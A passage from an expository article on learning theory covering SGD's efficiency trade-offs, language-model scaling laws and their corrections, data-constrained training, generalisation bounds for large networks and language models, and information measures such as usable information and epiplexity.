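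A larger model class lowers the approximation error but usually raises the estimation error, which can be lowered by adding examples. The optimisation error depends on a tolerance ρ, the amount by which the training error may exceed its minimum. Enlarging the class, adding examples and reducing ρ all increase computing time. Bottou and Bousquet minimise the expected sum of the three errors, subject to limits on the number of examples and on computing time.

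They call a problem *small-scale* if the examples run out before computing time does. The learner can then make ρ negligible, and the ordinary statistical theory applies. A problem is *large-scale* if time runs out first. The learner may then do better by stopping the minimisation early and using the time saved to process more examples.

### Why a poor optimiser can be the best learner

Ordinary gradient descent uses all m examples at every step, so a step takes about m · d operations for a linear model with d weights. If the cost function is convex and curves upwards around its minimum, each step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error, and about κ · log(1/ρ) steps are enough to reduce it to about ρ. The factor κ measures how unevenly the cost function curves in different directions.

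SGD uses one random example per step, so each step takes only about d operations. But the steps are noisy, and SGD needs about νκ²/ρ of them, where ν measures the noise. Reducing ρ from 10^(−2) to 10^(−10) multiplies the number of steps by 5 for gradient descent and by 100 million for SGD.

A learner has no use for such precision. If the estimation error is 1%, reducing the optimisation error far below 1% hardly changes the predictions on new cases. To bring the total excess error down to about ε, it is enough to set ρ to about ε. Gradient descent also needs enough examples to reduce the estimation error to ε. Depending on the problem, that takes between about d/ε and d/ε² examples. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the running times are therefore

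- between κd²/ε and κd²/ε² for gradient descent, and
- νκ²d/ε for SGD.

Making the result ten times more accurate takes SGD ten times as long and gradient descent between ten and a hundred times as long. The bound for SGD does not depend on the number of examples, because each step takes the same amount of computation however many are available.

These are upper bounds, and the constants can cancel SGD's advantage. For a probability model that contains the true distribution, ν is about d, so both bounds grow like d². If the estimation error also falls at the fastest rate, SGD removes only logarithmic factors from the bound and adds a factor of κ. Its advantage is clearest when the estimation error falls slowly.

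SGD did much better in the comparison on real text. In a 2011 expanded version of the paper, Bottou and Bousquet trained linear models to recognise one category of Reuters news articles. They used 781,265 articles for training and 23,149 for testing, with 47,152 features based on word frequencies. The hinge and logistic costs in the table are two convex substitutes for counting mistakes, and SVMLight, SVMPerf and TRON are specialised optimisers.

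| Cost | Method | Training time | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | SVMLight | 23,642 seconds | 6.02% |
| Hinge | SVMPerf | 66 seconds | 6.03% |
| Hinge | SGD | 1.4 seconds | 6.02% |
| Logistic | TRON, ρ = 0.01 | 30 seconds | 5.68% |
| Logistic | TRON, ρ = 0.001 | 44 seconds | 5.70% |
| Logistic | SGD | 2.3 seconds | 5.66% |

SGD matched the test error of SVMLight in 1.4 seconds instead of six and a half hours. TRON can find the minimum to ten digits in under a minute, which SGD cannot do, but the error on new articles stops falling long before the optimiser reaches that precision. In a second task, dividing sentences into phrases, SGD took 568 seconds and the standard optimiser took 4,335. SGD ended with a slightly higher value of the training objective, which the optimisers minimise (9,098 against 9,042), but scored 93.75% on new sentences, against 93.74% for the standard optimiser.

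Discarding data can also help a slower optimiser. With one second of computing time, the conjugate gradient method did much better on a random sample of 30,000 articles than on the full set. SGD reached the same quality sooner on the full set, without anyone having to guess the right subset size.

All these models have convex loss functions, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a poor local minimum. The experiments don't test problems like parity functions, where the difficulty is finding any useful direction to move in.

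### Training time that falls as data grow

A larger data set can also shorten training when the target accuracy is fixed. Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro (2008), in *SVM Optimization*, analysed an SGD method called PEGASOS for linear classifiers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they bounded its excess error after T operations on m examples by

W · √(d/T) + W/√m,

where W is the size of the weights in a good classifier. The second term is the estimation error. If m is only just large enough, this term uses up nearly all of the permitted error ε, and the optimiser has to be extremely precise. With more examples, it can be less careful.

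Let m₀ = W²/ε², the number of examples at which the estimation error alone equals ε. Solving for T gives

T = (d · W²/ε²) / (1 − √(m₀/m))².

The running time is about 460 times its unlimited-data value with 1.1m₀ examples, 12 times with 2m₀, and 4 times with 4m₀.

The experiments showed the same pattern on the Reuters articles and on a data set about forest cover. Near the minimum number of examples, adding 10–20% more cut the running time to about a fifth. On the forest data, using four times as many examples cut it to about a tenth. Optimisers that process the whole data set at each step can get slower with more data. To reach the same test error on the Reuters articles, SVMLight took about 23 minutes with 330,000 examples and 4.4 hours with 700,000.

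Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro chose the strength of the penalty on large weights by looking at the test set, which they admit is "slightly cheating". Their formula also describes only one algorithm, so unlike the cryptographic trade-offs, it does not show that every fast learner needs the extra examples. Hazan, Koren and Srebro (2011), in *Beating SGD*, later found a faster method for the same problem. It takes less time than reading the whole required training set, because it looks at only some of the set's entries.

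### Scaling laws for language models

Bottou and Bousquet kept the hypothesis class fixed and left the approximation error out of their calculations. For language models, choosing the size of the class is one of the main decisions, and no theorem gives the three errors, so researchers train many models and fit a formula to the results.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Let N be the number of parameters (adjustable weights) and D the number of training tokens. The usual formula is

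L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, since text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the approximation error of a model with N parameters. B/D^β combines the estimation and optimisation errors, because fewer tokens also mean fewer training steps in a single pass over the data.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND operations. For each token, computing the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and computing the gradient takes about four more operations per parameter.

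In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, and they recommended using most of any additional compute to make the model larger. For a tenfold increase in compute, they recommended a model about 5.4 times larger, trained on only 1.9 times as much data.

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each when compute grows tenfold. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, had used about the same compute with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Chinchilla answered about 67.5% of the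 questions correctly, compared with 60% for Gopher.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 result and found three causes for the disagreement. The 2020 analysis had left out the computation in the model's last layer, raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of training small models, and not tuned the optimiser separately for each model size. After they corrected these problems, their result closely matched that of Hoffmann and colleagues.

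The 2022 paper also contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from one of its graphs and found that the published constants fitted them poorly. The original team found that the optimiser had stopped too early during curve fitting, which is an optimisation error in the sense used above.

### A worked allocation

The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Suppose the budget is Chinchilla's, 5.88 × 10^23 operations. Since 6ND is fixed, making the model 1% larger means using about 1% less data. The approximation term then falls by α% of its value and the data term rises by β% of its value. At the best allocation these changes cancel:

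α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β.

Solving this together with 6ND = C gives about 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. This is nearly what Hoffmann and colleagues chose for Chinchilla. The constants they published give about 32 billion parameters and 3.0 trillion tokens, which contradicts their recommendation.

At the best allocation, the approximation term is 0.080 and the data term is 0.076, which bring the total loss to about 1.97. For Gopher, the terms are 0.050 and 0.132. The model was large enough but was trained on too little data. According to the formula, a well-balanced run could have reached the same loss as Gopher with half the compute.

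Along this curve, the part of the loss above E falls as C^(−0.178), so halving it takes about 49 times as much compute.

Near the optimum, the balance between model size and data has little effect on loss. A model with half as many parameters can reach the same loss if it trains on about 3.4 trillion tokens. Training then takes 26% more compute, but each prediction takes half as much. Developers therefore often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter when they expect many people to use the model. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

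### When text is scarce

For a budget of 10^26 operations, the same formula recommends about a trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens. FineWeb, a large public collection of filtered web text, had about 15 trillion tokens when it appeared in 2024. A developer who has used all the suitable text can still buy more computers, but the formula no longer describes how to use them. In Bottou and Bousquet's terms, even a very large training run is small-scale if it is limited by the number of examples rather than by computing time.

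The simplest response is to repeat the data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that training for up to four passes over the same text was almost as good as training on new text. With many more passes, the benefit of additional compute fell to zero.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss can go on a fixed data set, in their case 200 million tokens, if compute is unlimited. More passes over the data and more parameters helped at first, but eventually the models overfitted, fitting the training text at the expense of new text. *Weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, prevented this, but the best setting was about 30 times stronger than usual. With that setting, loss fell steadily as the models grew, so Kim and colleagues could estimate the loss of an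 infinitely large model.

Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered this limit further. With all the changes combined, the baseline method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the estimated limit. Most of the benefit of averaging can be kept without running many models, since a single model an eighth of the group's size, trained to imitate the group, retained 83% of it.

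Such a limit resembles sample complexity, which also does not restrict computing. But it applies only to the training methods that Kim and colleagues tried, so another method might need still less data. Their data set was also tens of thousands of times smaller than those of leading models. They relied on fitted curves to predict that the savings would persist at larger sizes.

Changing the prediction task is another option. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models to fill in randomly hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. Each pass hides different tokens, so the model gets new prediction problems from repeated text. These models did worse than next-token models when compute was scarce, but better when data were scarce and compute was plentiful.

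### How much came from better algorithms

The constants in a scaling law describe one way of training, and they change when the method or the data improve. OpenAI recently published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A curve fitted to the earlier models would not have predicted the faster fall.

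In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve for *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The curve does not cover the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

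Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines "algorithmic progress" as a reduction in the compute needed for a given capability, whether through better algorithms or better data, and notes that the name is therefore misleading. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that the compute needed falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, two years of progress are equivalent to a 36-fold increase in compute.

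*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined publicly known training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each year, to separate the effects of data and algorithms. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12, and newer methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two factors multiply, the total reduction is a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year, far below the sixfold estimate.

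Scale may account for some of the difference. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, so their results could leave out most of the benefit of these improvements.

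## Whether guarantees without running time predict practice

Scaling laws predict a language model's loss quite well, but researchers obtained them by fitting curves to experiments. The theorems of learning theory have predicted the behavior of large networks less well, and one possible explanation is that they leave out running time. This explanation assumes that predictions from guarantees without running time are wrong in practice because of that omission, and that including running time would correct them.

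A theory that allows unlimited computing can imply that a problem is learnable when no usable algorithm can learn it, as with ciphers that have 300-bit keys. Counting worst-case running time can lead to the opposite error. Fitting three threshold units is NP-hard, which would suggest that training neural networks fails, but people train them successfully.

Ordinary statistical bounds are too pessimistic for large neural networks, since they allow far larger errors than the networks make. Ignoring limits on computation would normally make a theory too optimistic, so leaving out running time does not obviously explain this pessimism.

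### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on two copies of the same data, one with the true labels and one with every training label replaced by a random one. Nobody can predict random labels for new images, so the researchers expected training to fail or slow down substantially.

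The experiments used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. The results below are for training without any of the usual measures against overfitting.

| Data and network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, small Inception | True | 100% | 85.75% |
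| CIFAR10, small Inception | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| CIFAR10, one hidden layer of 512 units | True | 100% | 50.51% |
| CIFAR10, one hidden layer of 512 units | Random | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

With the same training settings as before, the networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on the test images. They also fitted images made of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all the training labels, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

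The usual measures against overfitting do not explain the good results on true labels. With weight decay and randomly cropped training images, the small Inception network scored 89.05% on the test images, only about three points more than without them.

### Why a bound over a whole class fails

The classical bounds limit the gap between training error and true error to some ε for every rule in a class at once, whatever the distribution of images and labels.

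One such distribution gives each CIFAR10 image a random label. The Inception network has a training error of 0% and a true error of about 90% on this distribution, so any valid ε for this class must be at least 0.9. The same ε applies when the images have their correct labels. The bound can then guarantee only an error of at most 90%, which is no better than guessing, although the true error is about 14%.

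More refined versions have the same problem. *Rademacher complexity* measures how well the rules in a class can match coin-flip labels on the given inputs, much as the experiment itself does. If a class can match almost any labels, its Rademacher complexity is close to the maximum and the resulting bound is vacuous. Even networks of modest size can do this. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples described by d numbers each. For the 50,000 CIFAR10 training images, each cropped to 2,352 numbers, that is 102,352 weights. The small Inception network has about 1.6 million.

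*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) notes that an optimiser may only ever reach part of a class, so its effective capacity can be smaller than the nominal one. Adding a time limit would improve the bound if training reached the good networks quickly and the memorising ones slowly, but Zhang and colleagues found that random labels increased training time "only by a small constant factor". Such a difference doesn't show up in a theory that distinguishes only polynomial from exponential time.

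In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer bounded the gap between training and test error in terms of the number of steps that SGD takes. Their proof uses *uniform stability*, a limit on how much replacing one training example can change the learned rule. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this property does not depend on the labels, so a bound based on it cannot distinguish a network that predicts well from one that memorises.

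### Analysing the algorithm and the data

The two cases differ in their data and in which rule the algorithm picks from the many that fit. For example, suppose a linear model has more weights than training examples, so that many settings of the weights fit every label exactly. If SGD starts with all weights at zero, each step adds a multiple of one training example to the weights, so the final weights are a weighted sum of the examples. If the examples are linearly independent, only one such sum fits all the labels, and it has the smallest norm (overall size) of all the solutions.

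One can also compute this solution directly by solving a system of linear equations. Zhang and colleagues did so for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, without preprocessing the images. The computation took less than three minutes, and the test error was 1.2%. Solving the equations directly would take just as long with random labels, so running time here does not indicate how well the rule will predict.

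A small norm does not fully explain good predictions either. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the digits with a wavelet transform, the norm rose from about 220 to 390, yet the test error halved. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) also shows that the size of the weights can fail to explain why a linear model predicts well. It poses the open problem of finding a tight bound that distinguishes natural labels from random ones.

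According to many newer explanations, training tends to select simple rules from those that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems justify choosing a simple *class* of rules, whereas in the newer explanations an *individual* rule counts as simple because it has, for example, a small norm. They argue that without a theorem connecting such properties to good predictions, calling them "simplicity" presents a substantive assumption as a familiar principle. Including running time in these explanations would not supply the missing theorem.

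### Guarantees for language models

A guarantee can favour individual rules without counting time if someone chooses the preference before seeing the data. Give each rule h a weight P(h) such that the weights add up to at most 1. In the union bound, allow rule h a chance of failure of δ · P(h) instead of an equal share. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all rules at once,

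true loss ≤ training loss + Δ · √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)),

where m is the number of independent examples and Δ is the range of possible losses. If rules with short descriptions get large weights, as in Solomonoff's theory, a model that compresses to few bits has a small gap.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues used this inequality to obtain the first *non-vacuous* bounds for language models, meaning bounds better than guessing. They treated whole documents as the examples, because neighbouring words are not independent. They also mixed each prediction with a small amount of uniform guessing, because the loss would otherwise have no upper limit. To make the model compressible, they trained only a small set of numbers that determine changes to the random starting weights, then rounded and compressed those numbers.

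For a compressed version of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the bound on loss was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The measured loss on new text was 10.53. The bound also guaranteed that the model's first choice of next token is right at least 3.6% of the time. Compression made the model much worse, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. The same network trained normally had a loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76, which is useless because it is higher than the loss from guessing.

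These bounds depend on structure in the data. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bounds got worse and no longer gave a guarantee about the model's top prediction, whereas a bound over the whole class would have stayed the same.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) then counted tokens instead of documents, using a version of the inequality that allows each token to depend on the earlier ones. A training set contains far more tokens than documents, so milder compression was enough to give non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which people use in practice.

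Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, sharpened the token-level bound. Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, b the number of bits that store each parameter after rounding, and v the size of the vocabulary. Up to a negligible term, the complexity is C = (N/D) · b · ln 2, and the loss is at most

training loss + C · ln v + Σ · √C + √(2C) + rounding loss,

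where Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. Take a vocabulary of 50,000, 20 tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter. Finzi and colleagues estimate that the terms after the training loss then add up to about 1.8. With a training loss of about 2, the guarantee is a loss of about 3.8, while guessing has a loss of about 11.

The bound improved with model size on the Pythia models, a family with up to 12 billion parameters and public training data. The evaluation excluded the largest model because rounding its weights failed. The information in a model can also be estimated from its loss curve. According to the scaling law, training on ten times as much text gives a model only about 4.3 times as much information, so the complexity per token should keep falling.

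None of these formulas includes training time, so a guarantee can ignore running time and still be informative about a large model. However, the formulas start from an already trained model, and the measured training loss includes any shortfall in optimisation. If someone trained the same network on the output of a cipher, the bound would still hold, but the training loss would be near that of guessing. A developer therefore cannot use these bounds to predict, before training, whether it will succeed. The token-level bounds also cover only new next tokens after the contexts in the training set. Finzi and colleagues say that their account does not explain why the information in a model is so low.

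The theorist Lance Fortnow questions how much such proofs matter. In *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), on the blog Computational Complexity, he says that talks at a mathematics conference overemphasised provably good learning algorithms. People trust air travel, he notes, because of its safety record and not because they understand the physics. A learned rule's safety record is its performance on a test set, which has its own guarantee. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 fresh test images are enough to estimate a fixed rule's error to within 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence. This holds however long it took to find the rule, provided nobody used the test images to choose it. But a test comes after training, so it cannot replace a theory that people can use to decide in advance what to train.

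### Hard problems that people solve routinely

Adding running time to the theory can make its predictions worse if the theory considers only the worst case. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow recalls a cartoon in a 1979 textbook in which an employee who cannot solve a problem tells the boss that many famous people can't solve it either. The moral was that one should give up once a problem turns out to be NP-complete. Fortnow writes that good tools can now often solve or closely approximate practical instances of such problems, including satisfiability, the travelling salesman problem and mixed-integer programming, which optimises a linear quantity when some of the variables must be whole numbers.

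This is consistent with the theorems about NP-hardness, which concern only the worst case. Predicting running time in practice also requires knowing which instances come up. In experiments on small sparse parity problems, where researchers specified the distribution of the data, training time grew roughly as predicted. Scaling laws also count operations, and they work because researchers fit them to the kind of text the models will learn from.

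Training time also doesn't fully explain how well a network predicts. A network can easily be trained to fit images with random labels, even though it is then useless on new images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimisation must be easy in practice for different reasons than those that make networks predict well.

### Usable information

Ignoring computation can, however, lead theory to the wrong answer on some questions, such as how much a learner can get out of a data set. In information theory, the *entropy* of a random outcome is the average number of bits needed to specify it, however much computing encoding and decoding take. A *pseudorandom generator* is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast algorithm can tell from coin flips. If it turns a 300-bit seed into a million bits, the output has an entropy of at most 300 bits, because the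 seed determines all of it. But a fast learner without the seed can't predict any bit noticeably better than by guessing, so to that learner the output looks like a million random bits.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, redefined information to take this into account. Choose a family V of predictors that the learner can use. Each predictor f gives probabilities for an outcome y, either after seeing x or without it. Let H_V(Y|X) be the smallest average loss, −log f[x](y), that any predictor in V achieves when it sees x, and let H_V(Y) be the smallest average loss without x. The *usable information* that X has about Y is the difference,

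I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

For example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent coin flips, written as 1 or −1, and let y be their product. Together they determine y, so the mutual information is one bit. Suppose V contains only predictors that add up weighted inputs and convert the total into a probability. Neither input is correlated with y, and the best predictor in V ignores both, so the usable information is zero. If someone computes the product x₁x₂ and supplies it as an input, the usable information rises to one bit.

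Computation can therefore create usable information, whereas processing X can never increase its mutual information with Y (a theorem called the *data-processing inequality*). Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example. A program that analyses ordinary language can do much more with a decrypted message than with the encrypted one, although the two contain the same information in Shannon's sense. Usable information can also depend on direction. When the predictors must be fast, for example, the input of a one-way function is much more informative about the output than the output is about the input.

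*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea to the internal representations of neural networks. These can encode an answer so nonlinearly that a simple predictor cannot use it.

Xu and colleagues also prove that a learner can estimate usable information from examples. Their bound on the estimation error grows with the Rademacher complexity of the family V. If V contains networks that can fit random labels, the bound is therefore likely to be as uninformative as the classical ones.

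The definition also takes the best predictor in V without counting the time it takes to find it. If V contains all fast predictors, it includes one with a cipher's secret key built in. The inputs then have a full bit of usable information about each label, even though no fast learner could discover the key.

### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, also criticise usable information for limiting only the time a model takes to make predictions. They further object that it measures how unpredictable data are and not how much structure a learner picks up from them. Their alternative splits a data set X into two parts, relative to a time limit T. Among all programs that can compute the probability of any data set, and generate samples, within T steps, let P* be the one that minimises

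|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))].

Here |P| is the length of the program P in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using P. The *epiplexity* S_T(X) is the length of P*, and the *time-bounded entropy* H_T(X) is the value of the second term when P = P*.

Noise has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every string the same probability. A repeating pattern such as 010101 has little of either. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator counts as noise for polynomial-time programs. A million bits generated from a random 300-bit seed have a time-bounded entropy of nearly a million bits and an epiplexity close to a small constant.

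Nobody can search through all programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks on the data. A simple estimate is the area under the training-loss curve and above the final loss. If the loss falls for a long time, the network is absorbing a lot of structure. A stricter method uses one network's predictions to train another and counts the bits needed to describe that process. This method is typically 2 to 10 times slower.

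### Synthetic data and data order

According to the data-processing inequality, a deterministic program cannot add information to the data it transforms. Yet models improve when developers train them on synthetic data, and AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level from little more than the rules. A learner with limited time can benefit from the output of a short program that would take too long for it to run.

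Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A fixed rule determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The model had to predict, from a random row of 64 cells, the row 48 steps later. With rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, it soon predicted perfectly. With rule 30, it made no progress, as if the rows were noise. With rule 54, which produces moving patterns that collide, the loss kept falling slowly and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three programs are almost the same length and take the same time to run, so neither length nor running time determines how much a learner can get from a program's output.

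How much structure a learner finds also depends on its computing budget. In another experiment with rule 54, models that predicted the final row directly had to learn more about the moving patterns as their budget grew. Above a certain budget, working through the intermediate rows one step at a time was better. The model then needed only the short rule, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be uncommon with natural data, where a larger budget should usually reveal more structure.

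The order of the data can matter a great deal to a fast learner, although it makes no difference to the total information in Shannon's theory. A learner that sees two large primes can easily predict their product, but one that sees the product first has to factor it to predict the primes. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if f is a one-way permutation, a fast learner needs more bits to predict f(x) and then x than to predict x and then f(x).

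They also trained models on chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the final position first. The position-first format was harder to predict but had higher estimated epiplexity, presumably because the model has to work out how the game could have reached that position. After further training on two new tasks, the two models solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the position-first model was much better at judging which side was ahead. A developer who compared only the training losses would have chosen the moves-first format.

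Comparisons of natural data are consistent with this. Web text had the highest estimated epiplexity, followed by chess games, and a set of small images had the lowest, with over 99% of its information counted as random. This ranking matches the experience that training on text helps with a wider range of tasks than training on images, though three data sets are weak evidence for a general rule.

### Objections to epiplexity

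Epiplexity measures how much structure data contains and does not bound a learner's error. Finzi and colleagues stress that a model can learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to the task at hand. The theory also proves little about how large epiplexity can get. They show that if one-way functions exist, some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as log n, where n is the length of the data in bits. This lower bound is far below the power-law growth they estimate for some natural data. They acknowledge that the estimate based on the loss curve isn't rigorous, since it need not be an upper bound on the program's length and does not guarantee that the program runs within the time limit.

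Other authors have found practical and conceptual limits to epiplexity. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither method of estimating it can produce, with little compute, a signal for each batch of data that gradient descent could use directly. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) considers simulated market data, from which a model may learn a lot about how crises unfold. If the learner also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the same data can fall sharply, so the value of a data set depends on what the learner already has.

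*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) objects that epiplexity is static, describing how much structure is available in principle but not how learning takes place. The cipher with a fixed key supports this objection. Given enough labelled examples, the shortest description of the labels is a fast program with the 300-bit key built in. By the formal definition, the labels then have an epiplexity of a little over 300 bits and almost no entropy. A network trained on the same examples would make no progress, so the epiplexity estimated from its loss curve would be close to zero. The estimate includes training time, but the formal definition limits only the finished program's running time.
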